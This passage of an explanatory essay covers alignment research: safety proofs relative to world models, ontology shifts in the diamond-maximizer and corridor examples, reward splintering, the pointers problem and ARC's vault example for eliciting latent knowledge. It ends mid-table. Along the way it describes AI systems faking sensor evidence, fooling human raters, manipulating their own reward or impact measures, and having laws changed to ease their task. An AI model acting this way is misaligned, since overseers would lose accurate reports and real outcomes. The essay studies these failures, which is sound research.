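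Early papers on the method claimed that Eve could supply the devices. Primaatmaja and colleagues reject this because a malicious device could pass the test and then broadcast disguised information about the key. They conclude that the devices may be uncharacterized but not untrusted.

The definition of security also does not cover the isolation of the laboratories. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) explains that the definition compares the real protocol with an ideal one. If the laboratories are poorly isolated, the key can leak in both cases. A protocol could therefore satisfy the definition perfectly while the key leaks through a power cable.

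Some assumptions can be dropped from the list. The same paper notes that Alice and Bob need not separately assume that quantum theory is complete, meaning that no better theory would let Eve predict more. Completeness follows from the theory being correct and from other assumptions cryptographers usually make. Assumptions about the physical world outside the devices are harder to remove by proof.

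Assuming less about the devices requires a demanding experiment. In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked two atoms by fibre. Over 11 km, they collected 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours and estimated a secure yield of 0.112 bits per pair, or about 0.06 bits a second. At 100 km, they showed only that the rate would be positive with unlimited data.

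Both atoms were in one laboratory with the fibre on spools, and the experiment did not rule out signals between the atoms during measurement. Antonio Acín, one of the physicists behind the device-independent approach, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Device-independent quantum key distribution at 100 kilometers achieved for the first time* (2026) that this setup simulates distant users but is not exactly the same as having them. *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) describes a later experiment that also used spooled fibre.

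### Proofs about AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system may remain a network that nobody understands.

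The link problem arises because the guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". If the model leaves out a way the system affects people, the proof can be valid and the system still harmful. The definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. This is the right requirement, just as I(K; everything Eve observes) = 0 was for the radio, but meeting it depends on knowing which effects are relevant.

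"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, assumptions stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 resembles device-independent cryptography, but it is available only for some properties. According to the paper, a verifier without a world model can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. Alice and Bob can learn about secrecy from a score computed from inputs and outputs, but whether a household robot's action injures somebody depends on what happens after the output.

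Physics alone would not settle such questions either. In the paper's example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Those facts have to come from observation, which is incomplete.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model adequately. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Keeping the bound at 99% over a million steps requires an ε of about one in 100 million.

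The formula also requires ε to hold on the steps the chosen policy takes. Suppose developers generate many policies and keep one that passes verification. If the model wrongly treats a dangerous shortcut as safe, policies that use it also pass, and may score better on the task. The search can then favour policies that rely on the model's errors, as it favoured the overrated plan among a million.

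The paper's second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be seriously dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system's network, in a form nobody can audit, and it might not contain the variables in the safety specification. The paper acknowledges that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to describe human beings.

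For that case it suggests replacing the single prediction for each person with a set of possible behaviours, and proving the guarantee for all of them. This follows the same logic as the device-independent protocols. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong, as long as people's real behaviour lies in the set. A wider set is safer to assume, but it can make the proof impossible. If the set includes a person who runs into the robot, no policy can rule out a collision.

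The third reply is that the objection applies to every approach, because any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This answers the charge that guaranteed safe AI is worse off than its rivals, but it doesn't show that the guarantee will be strong enough. Stating assumptions is still useful because some of them can be monitored. In the paper's plan for a self-driving car, monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. Like the abort rule in key distribution, this turns some dangerous errors into interruptions, but only for assumptions that the car's sensors can check.

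The specification needs a link as well. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system optimizes strongly. They also require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. This limits the optimization pressure, though a system can still completely satisfy a wrong specification.

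Level 4 on their scale for specifications uses formal logic at the top and neural networks underneath to connect human concepts to physical states. The logic may be faultless, but the connection is a learned proxy, like the reward models already described.

The proposal is strongest for narrow devices. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated some formally verified systems through the physics of the hardware. They propose building up from simple sensors and chips, each with a physical proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering. They also suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A DNA sequence is easy to link to a formal term, so a synthesizer's proof can be very good. The proof would cover a list of pathogens, and somebody would still have to decide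 which sequences belong on it.

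## What happens to a precise goal when the agent's model of the world changes?

A safety proof about a device relies on a model that engineers choose and then keep. But a learning agent replaces its model as evidence comes in, and the terms of its goal may not correspond to anything in the new model. Byrnes suspects that this will happen to concepts such as manipulation, but it can also happen to a goal about something as well defined as diamond.

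### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site started by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition is more precise than any we have of human happiness. To remove other difficulties, the example assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, that its processor is separate from the rest of the world, and that there are no similar agents.

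Two things can still go wrong. First, physicists may be mistaken about what diamond consists of. Defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons requires defining a proton, and if we define a proton by its quarks, we may later learn that quarks have parts too. Arbital calls this the problem of the unknown substrate. Second, programmers may know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it. This is the problem of the unknown representation.

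*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a common picture of rational agents that it calls "reductive utility", in which a utility function assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. This picture is especially a problem when the agent doesn't know the universe's underlying physics. New physics changes the list of possible configurations, and the old function has no values for the new ones.

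### Why AIXI's hypotheses contain no diamonds

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power. It sends out motor commands and receives sense data and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could predict what it will receive from what it sends out. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict badly lose theirs. AIXI chooses the command with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the programs according to their weights. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than *l* bits and run in less than time *t*.

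Suppose programmers want to replace AIXI's reward with the number of diamonds in the world. They know what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits from AIXI's webcam, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. One successful program might contain a model of every atom nearby, but in an unknown format. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization that evolves in it, and gets that civilization to predict AIXI's next input. To count diamonds using this program, a utility function would have to decode the civilization's thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had worked out how much diamond AIXI's surroundings contain.

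No general rule identifies the diamonds in every program that AIXI might use to model the world. Rewarding AIXI for webcam pictures of diamonds would need no such rule, but AIXI could earn that reward by having pictures of diamonds put in front of the webcam.

### AIXI-atomic

Programmers could instead allow only hypotheses that they can read. In an Arbital example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. They measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

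AIXI-atomic is AIXI-tl with its hypotheses restricted in this way. It works as follows.

1. Each hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Its rules reproduce everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent, with ad hoc patches where necessary.
2. Each simulated universe contains one computer that runs the agent. A fixed rule turns the simulated light that reaches the webcam into predicted sense data.
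3. The agent gives each universe a prior probability and updates it on what the webcam shows.
4. For each possible action, the agent counts the diamond in every simulated future, weights the counts by probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

The utility function gives the right count in every universe the agent considers, but the real universe is not one of them. Real carbon atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, and none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes atoms as having parts.

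A person who wanted diamonds and learned about nuclei would conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds under the new description. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. AIXI-atomic has no rule for it. According to Arbital, the simplest classical universe that fits the new evidence contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam.

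This explanation can become the more probable one even if it starts out very improbable. Suppose it begins a million times less probable than an ordinary atomic universe. The agent then takes a series of yes-or-no readings that quantum physics predicts with certainty, but each result would have a probability of only 1/2 in the atomic universe. After 20 readings, the ratio has changed by a factor of 2²⁰, about 1.05 million, so the two explanations are about equally probable. After 40, the giant computer is about a million times more probable.

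The agent's count of diamond changes when its model of the world does. If the giant-computer hypothesis is true, everything that people call diamond is data in the computer's memory, so the atomic count ignores it. An action that would make a tonne of diamond in our world now adds to the count only if the universe is the ordinary atomic one. The probability of that is about one in a million, so the action's expected value is about one gram. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of somehow causing 10 kilograms of diamond to form outside the giant computer is worth about ten grams, so the agent prefers it. These numbers are only an illustration, and according to Arbital it is not obvious what such an agent would do.

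Arbital describes the failure metaphorically, saying that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of ontologically fundamental carbon, meaning carbon that has no parts. The metaphor is exact because an agent that rules out universes made of quarks behaves the same as one that is indifferent to what happens in them. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all universes *w*, of P(*w*) · U(*w*, *a*). A universe with zero probability adds nothing to any action's expected utility, and a universe in which U is the same whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every action's. Neither can change which action has the highest expected utility.

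Programmers who know quantum mechanics could avoid this mistake, but they could make the same one about whatever physics comes next. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century. Arbital therefore recommends a design that does not depend on knowing the true basic physics, or at least a clear warning if it does.

A realistic agent would probably meet this problem well before it discovered any new physics. It would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. A better method of computation could change the most efficient way to represent diamond, and the old utility function would then no longer refer to anything in the agent's model, even though the agent had learned nothing new about carbon. According to Arbital's page, there is no known formal account of how to reason with probabilities over such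 multi-level models, even with infinite computing power.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion there that the problem is largely an artifact of the diamond example, which encourages people to define a goal directly in terms of a fixed model of the world.

### A corridor that grows by one cell

The same page reports no candidate formula for utility rebinding, but de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already proposed one for very small models. These models have a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to a new hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probabilities depend on that state.

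The programmers defined the utility function U on the states of the agent's old model, O₀. For the new model, O₁, De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution, written U∘φ. In the terms used earlier for proxy scores, φ is the link.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match up the corresponding states, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To achieve this, he borrows bisimulation from computer science, in which each of two systems can simulate the other. He also fits a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

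For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The best maps make this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the translated predictions match the model's own, and it grows as they diverge. Read from right to left, the product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts there what action x will do, and translates the result back. The term A₀φ also translates a state into the old model, then predicts the sensor readings, which need no translating back because both models use the same sensors. The last two terms compare the old model's predictions with translations through the new one.

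In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that lowered the sum. The table gives the best φ from 10 runs, then the resulting utilities. The last row adds a calculation for a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

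| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of being old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of being old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of being old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end (old cell 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal had been old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

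The goal carries over as one would hope, and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor.

The sensor terms determine how φ maps the two ends. If φ gave the new right end a probability p of being a middle cell, the translated model would predict the reading "right end" with probability 1 − p. The penalty would then be −ln(1 − p), which is zero only when p is zero.

The middle cell has no exact counterpart, and the fit there is poor. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 always arrives in cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 only 36%, cell 5 about 50%, and staying in cell 3 14%. When a state is translated into the other model and back, the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time, because translating five cells into four loses information. De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers the original information holds for the ends but not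 for the middle.

The corridor goal is also unusually easy to carry over, because the agent's sensor detects the right end directly. The last row of the table shows what happens without that help. In the four-cell corridor, old cell 3 is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the five-cell corridor, these descriptions fit different cells. The fitted map gives full utility to the cell next to the right end and about half to the other. The map is based on how the models behave and uses no information about which description the programmers had in mind.

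### What the method leaves open

The hill climbing found several local optima, maps that no small change could improve. De Blanc reported the best of 10 runs, but an eleventh might have found a better one. An agent that used this method after an ontology shift could therefore end up with a goal that depended on where the search started.

The method requires the sets of possible sensor readings and actions to stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that gets a new camera. It also does not cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths.

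De Blanc acknowledges that the method also cannot handle large models. The two maps for the corridor have 20 entries each. A model that tracks 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. In practice, de Blanc would have programmers write the utility function for one model and translate it to all the others before turning the agent on. They would need to know in advance which models the agent might use, and the programmers of AIXI-atomic did not know this.

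The criterion can also fail to distinguish states that look alike to the agent. Suppose the corridor turns out to have a side room where the sensor gives the same reading as at the right end. The sensor penalty for that room is −ln q, where q is the probability that φ gives to its being the old right end. If q were zero, the penalty would be infinite, so the fitted map must give the room some probability of being the right end, and the room gets a utility of q. If moving left and right there also has the same effects as at the right end, the criterion can't distinguish the two places. The translated goal would then have the same weakness as a goal about webcam pictures, even though the programmers had defined the original goal over positions.

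The paper got a mixed reception in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion. One reader thought that choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. That complaint applies to each term but not to the sum, which includes both directions and so stays the same when the two models are swapped. The first reader's doubt is harder to answer, and de Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and writes that he wanted to open the subject, not settle it.

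*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a linear map that recovers the old model's features exactly from the new model's. Such a map may not exist for a given pair of models.

### Rescuing the utility function

De Blanc's method computes a new utility function but doesn't address what makes a translation right. *Rescuing the utility function*, an Arbital article, proposes an answer. Suppose people valued warmth as a real property of the outside world, and then scientists discovered that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The article recommends concluding that warm water is as warm as it ever was and that its warmth consists of moving particles, rather than that heat doesn't exist and nothing valuable is left.

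When X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default value Y as they valued X. AIXI-atomic breaks this rule when it stops counting any carbon that has parts.

Consistency alone does not favour the rule. Arbital describes a confused person who wants to resolve the tension between a love of warmth and the new physics. Two other people have already resolved it, one by losing all feeling for warmth and the other by valuing disordered kinetic energy. Neither wants to change, so the confused person could consistently end up as either. Arbital instead appeals to people who have not yet decided, on the grounds that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere doesn't seem sensible.

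Applying the rule also requires knowing what X consists of. Physicists have worked this out in detail for heat. An agent whose network has reorganized itself would first have to establish that some new internal variable represents the parts of whatever an old variable represented. This is again the problem of linking internal variables to the things they represent, so the rule specifies which translation we want but not how to find it.

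Some cases are harder. Suppose people valued warmth, and thought the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace were the same thing. They then learn from physics that the two have little in common. They might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or they might change their minds about valuing the heat of peppers.

Sometimes the old model was simply wrong. Arbital gives the example of people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on its value. Electricity might be the nearest thing to caloric in modern physics, but hardly anyone would want to value electricity for that reason. Arbital suggests returning to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and connecting that feeling to kinetic energy.

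A map like de Blanc's cannot go back in this way. It matches the states of the old model to their nearest counterparts in the new one, whether or not the old states were a mistake. To do better, the agent would need some record of what its programmers wanted when they wrote the goal.

Arbital applies the same advice to free will and moral responsibility. It recommends mapping these ideas onto a coherent picture of the universe as well as possible, and keeping them even if the intuitive version makes no sense. In these terms, Byrnes doubts that the concept of manipulation has any natural rescue in a good enough model of human beings, while Arbital assumes that people should look for one before giving up.

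Explicit moral beliefs raise a further choice. In an Arbital example, Alice believes in private property, then realizes that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the publicly owned atmosphere. She could keep her theory and accept that she owns a changing collection of atoms, or she could start again from her basic feelings about ownership and deserved reward and perhaps reach a different theory. Her belief did not come from a factual mistake, so nothing forces her to start again. Arbital gives arguments on both sides and does not settle which kinds of belief a rescue should preserve.

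### Model splintering

AIXI-atomic and the corridor both involve a sudden change of theory, but many shifts are smaller. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) divides the problem into several that he thinks need different solutions. A model may become more or less detailed, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic theory. The context may change, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. Or the goal may refer to nothing, as when someone with no sister tells a system to find his sister.

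Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, groups such cases under the idea of model splintering. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places them on a continuum from changes of ontology to the question of whether a repainted car is still a car.

*Reward splintering for AI design* explains the idea with happiness. Like most labels of its kind, "happiness" stands for a bundle of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, say that they are happy and have certain chemicals in their brains. The concept splinters when some of these features occur without the others. Somebody whose face muscles are frozen can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Reward splintering happens when an agent's reward depends on a label that splinters in this way.

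The post's main example is an AI system whose reward depends on whether people click a button to say they were happy with an interaction. The system later adds smiling to its model and finds that smiles and clicks almost always go together in its training data. Pursuing either one brings about the other until the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The training data fit a reward for clicks and a reward for smiles almost equally well, but in the wider world the system would have to act differently to maximize each.

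The post proposes a measure of this. The agent collects several reward functions that all fit the training data, and gives more weight to those that fit better and are simpler. It calculates the most reward it could get from each function by pursuing that one alone, and takes the weighted average. It then calculates the most that a single policy could get from the weighted mixture of the functions. The difference between these two numbers is the reward the agent loses by having to pursue all the functions at once.

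De Blanc's corridor can serve as a test. In the four-cell corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same cell. In the five-cell corridor they are cells 5 and 4, and de Blanc grants that a person might conceivably choose cell 4. The agent can score 1 on either reading alone, so the weighted average of the best scores is 1. With equal weights, the agent can score at most 0.5 on the mixture, because it can stand in only one of the cells. The gap is 0.5, compared with zero in the four-cell corridor. If the agent gave the right end nine times the weight of the other reading, the gap would be 0.1.

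This improves on a map that returns one answer without warning, because a large gap signals that the agent should be careful. But the measure detects disagreement only among the reward functions that the agent has considered. AIXI-atomic could not produce a candidate reward for nuclei with six protons, so its candidates might all agree and still fail to reward the diamond that people wanted.

An agent that detects splintering can act conservatively, for example by pursuing something close to the minimum of the candidate rewards, so that it doesn't score very badly on any plausible reading. In the corridor, no cell satisfies both readings, so the plain minimum is zero everywhere and gives little guidance. The post suggests a smoothed minimum, which would at least favour cells 4 and 5.

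Learning more can also help an agent handle conflicts between its goals. The post describes a hypothetical AI system that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with one reward for making people happy and another for enforcing the law. The two rewards never apply to the same situation in training, so the system has no rule for combining them when they later conflict. If it then forms the concept of human approval and sees that people approve of both goals, it may be able to infer what they would want in such cases.

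The agent's own actions can also cause splintering. During training, the law is fixed, or changes for reasons unrelated to the system. A system powerful enough to influence the law could make enforcement easy by having the law changed. Under the old model, "enforce the law" and "ensure that people obey the current rules" meant nearly the same thing, but a strong optimizer would exploit the difference. The post recommends extra caution about this kind of splintering.

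### When rebinding is a value judgement

So far, a bad translation has looked like a mistake about facts. Sometimes all the facts are known and the translation is still undecided.

Before the diamond maximizer learns about nuclei, its model contains only one kind of carbon. Afterwards it can distinguish ordinary carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds. The old goal does not determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the old model did not distinguish the two. The answer would affect what the agent does. Nitrogen turns into carbon-14 when its nuclei absorb neutrons and give off protons, so an agent that counts carbon-14 gains a new use for nitrogen. It would also have to decide how to value a diamond that slowly decays, since half of any amount of carbon-14 turns back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

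Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but then they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of the same ones, including a smaller frontal cortex and probably some empathy, but not recursive language. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Whoever redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides that question, perhaps without noticing.

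The post on reward splintering makes a related point about people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. A psychologist might find it useful, and harmless, to say that they have a different kind of happiness from other people. But the same redefinition would let an AI system that aims to increase happiness freely sacrifice these people's happiness to other goals, so the choice of definition becomes a moral decision once a reward depends on it.

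The risk is greatest for an agent that maximizes. An agent with the goal of creating as many persons as possible would look for the arrangement of parts that qualifies as a person and takes the fewest resources to make. The boundary of "person" would matter only in a few odd cases under weak optimization, but a maximizer might produce almost nothing except those cases.

Values may also be built into an agent's model before anyone writes a utility function. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2025) argues that part of what humans and other animals value lies in how they divide up the space of possibilities. If a new model merges two states that the old one kept apart, no utility function on the new model can assign them different utilities. An agent that simplifies its model to save computing power could therefore lose a preference even though no one changed its goal.

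Arbital suggests separating the mechanical part of the problem from the moral part. A method could first rebind "carbon" to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, then identify the edge cases and ask people about them. To find the clear cases, programmers might search each new model for anything that fits a description of diamond. "Things with strong bonds to four similar things" would also match silicon, whose crystals have the same arrangement, so the description would also have to mention carbon-12's six protons, six neutrons and six electrons. This works only if the new model represents such particles. The search might be easier if all the agent's hypotheses were in a form that people can read, where diamond is likely to be its own category.

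Asking people what the goal means raises the same problem, because the agent has to find them in its new model. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has to identify programmers in terms of those fields before it can ask them about diamonds.

The agent may also have a reason to influence the answer. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for agents that change the world as little as possible, notes that such an agent measures its impact with its own world model, so it could satisfy the measure by altering the model to make its actions appear to have little effect. Asking for advice has a similar weakness. The post on reward splintering describes how an agent that can predict people's answers to each question it could ask comes close to choosing its own reward when it chooses a question.

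One goal of Arbital's research agenda is to prove that the agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its later actions cannot change. The question of what the programmers meant by "diamond" would then have an answer before the agent learned about nuclei, and the agent's task would be to find it.

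## Can the link be learned from human judgements?

An agent could try to learn what its programmers meant by "diamond" by watching what they do and asking them questions. Nobody would then have to write the translation by hand. But the people it learns from see only part of the world and describe it with their own variables, which may have no counterparts in the agent's model.

### The pointers problem

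Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. He models a person as an agent who maximizes expected utility. That utility is mostly a function of latent variables in the person's world model, such as trees, cars and other people.

People have preferences about the true values of these variables, whatever their own estimates are. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. In another of Wentworth's examples, people pay a contractor to etch their names on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If the contractor leaves the names off, the customers will probably never know, but they still won't have got what they wanted.

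An AI system that learns from people's judgements learns their estimates of how good a world is, which depend on what they are shown. Suppose the system shows a person pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in one of them. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important, the pictures may not show it, and the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. Sometimes the pictures do include mass graves, mostly from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may then learn that people dislike news reports of genocide, and choose a world in which the killing goes unreported.

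Wentworth also considers a system that describes its possible actions and asks people to rank them. This could work if people could predict every effect of each action, but they lack the processing power and their models of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their models at all. For example, a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering, so their ranking of plans that use it would mean little.

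Watching people's choices reveals even less. Let A be the happiness of Alice's neighbours, and B the happiness of people she will never meet or affect. Her choices cannot change B, so whether her utility is A + B or A − B, any two of her options differ in utility only by their difference in A. No record of her choices can therefore show which utility she has. This doesn't matter for her own decisions, but a powerful AI system acting on her behalf might be able to change B, and would need to know whether to raise or lower it.

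A person may also want ghosts to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are, even though ghosts do not exist. Wentworth uses this case to show that "actually satisfying" somebody's values makes sense only if the variables in that person's model correspond to something outside it. The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Even saying that the ranking in the genocide case differs from the true utility assumes that the true utility is well defined.

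A system that tries to help can therefore use either the person's world model or a better one of its own. The person's model contains all the inputs to the utility function, but its predictions are only as good as the person's. The system's own model predicts better but may not contain those inputs. Improving it further does not solve this problem, because the utility function would still refer to variables in the person's model.

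Wentworth sees hope in some cases. Unlike ghosts, trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice this pattern.

A reviewer of the post pointed out that de Blanc had studied nearly the same question, except that he translated between two models held by one agent. The reviewer also thought that Wentworth had left out how people learn. A person starts with a very loose model and many hypotheses that fill it in. In the reviewer's formal version, the loose model has a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each state. Each hypothesis has its own set of states S and a map ι from S to S₀, so the reward for a state s in S is r(ι(s)). De Blanc fits his map after the model has changed, whereas here the agent has a map for each hypothesis from the start.

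This resolves the paradox of a utility function defined on a wrong model, because the loose model is vague enough to be true of many possible worlds. But someone then has to supply a map for every hypothesis an AI system might use, including hypotheses no person has thought of. The reviewer suggests that the system should start from the user's own hypotheses and outperform the user through better access to information and computers. It remains an open question how such a system should choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations but give different rewards.

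### Is this one problem?

Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, separates several problems that people discuss under this name. One is ontology mismatch, which Wentworth's dilemma describes. Another is that nobody can evaluate a whole world, so it is unclear what a person's values would be after more thought. A third is identifiability. A person who perfectly maximizes a utility function behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes its negative, and Stuart Armstrong found that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the wrong explanation.

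One reader rejected that last example, arguing that a value is whatever makes certain decisions more likely, so a supposed hatred of ice cream that always leads someone to buy it is just a liking for ice cream. This definition would rule out the perfect minimizer, but it doesn't help with Alice, whose decisions don't depend on B.

Demski's example of ontology mismatch is depression. Suppose people think of depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI system models symptoms that reinforce one another and has no variable for the condition. The system should be able to treat depression better than people can. It would fail if it aimed to convince people that they were cured, or if it fell back on the cruder human model. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models, but Demski notes there may be no good one.

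He proposes a test from the person's point of view. Someone with a crude idea of depression can still have good reason to think that an outstanding psychiatrist judges it more accurately. Similarly, people might come to believe that a system's estimates track the truth about what they care about, even if they could not follow its model. Demski stresses that the estimates must correlate with the truth and not just with people's own estimates, because a system could match those by fooling people. This is a better aim, but people would still have to judge whether a system meets it, and that judgement is also a proxy.

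Demski also thinks the ghost example matters only in a stronger version. Most people who stop believing in ghosts keep their other values. He therefore imagines someone who values honesty, hard work and not killing relatives because she believes ancestral ghosts want this of her. She would not trust her own reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist. An AI system could predict that reaction, but she would not want it to treat the prediction as her considered values.

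A critic of Wentworth's account objected that it combines this problem with the problem of building a training signal. Suppose a person talks to an alien until both understand exactly what human happiness is, but the alien doesn't care about it. The alien's model isn't missing a variable, so the case is very different from a child believing in ghosts. The critic added that what counts as a pointer would depend on the alien. One alien might obey a sentence, another might need labelled examples, and a third might acquire human values only through neurosurgery, so the word "pointer" would cover a whole plan for alignment.

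Wentworth replied that a pointer can fail for reasons other than a missing referent. Even if the concept exists in the other mind, someone still has to identify it precisely enough that the instruction, examples or surgery cannot pick out something else. He treats getting a system to follow a correct specification as a separate problem.

The critic is right that these are different failures, and they need different remedies. If the person's variable has no counterpart, there is no correct link to learn. When a counterpart exists, there is a correct link, but training may instead find an incorrect one that fits the same examples.

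### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, concentrates on questions that have clear answers. The announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. A predictor trained on camera recordings takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might put a fake diamond on the pedestal, or make the camera show an old picture while a thief empties the vault.

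Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the system can fool every sensor. They point out that if the predictor correctly forecasts a misleading video, the tampering must have affected its calculation somewhere. They want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

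Nobody can label the cases in which people are fooled. The natural strategy is to train the reporter on cases that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI system operates the vault, and hope that it also answers correctly elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They model both the predictor and the human as networks of variables linked by probabilities.

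The direct translator maps the predictor's variables to the human's. The predictor might record what is at each position (x, y, z), while the human has one variable for where the diamond is. The translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human's variable to the diamond's position.

The human simulator takes only the actions and the videos from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

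| Case | What the video shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
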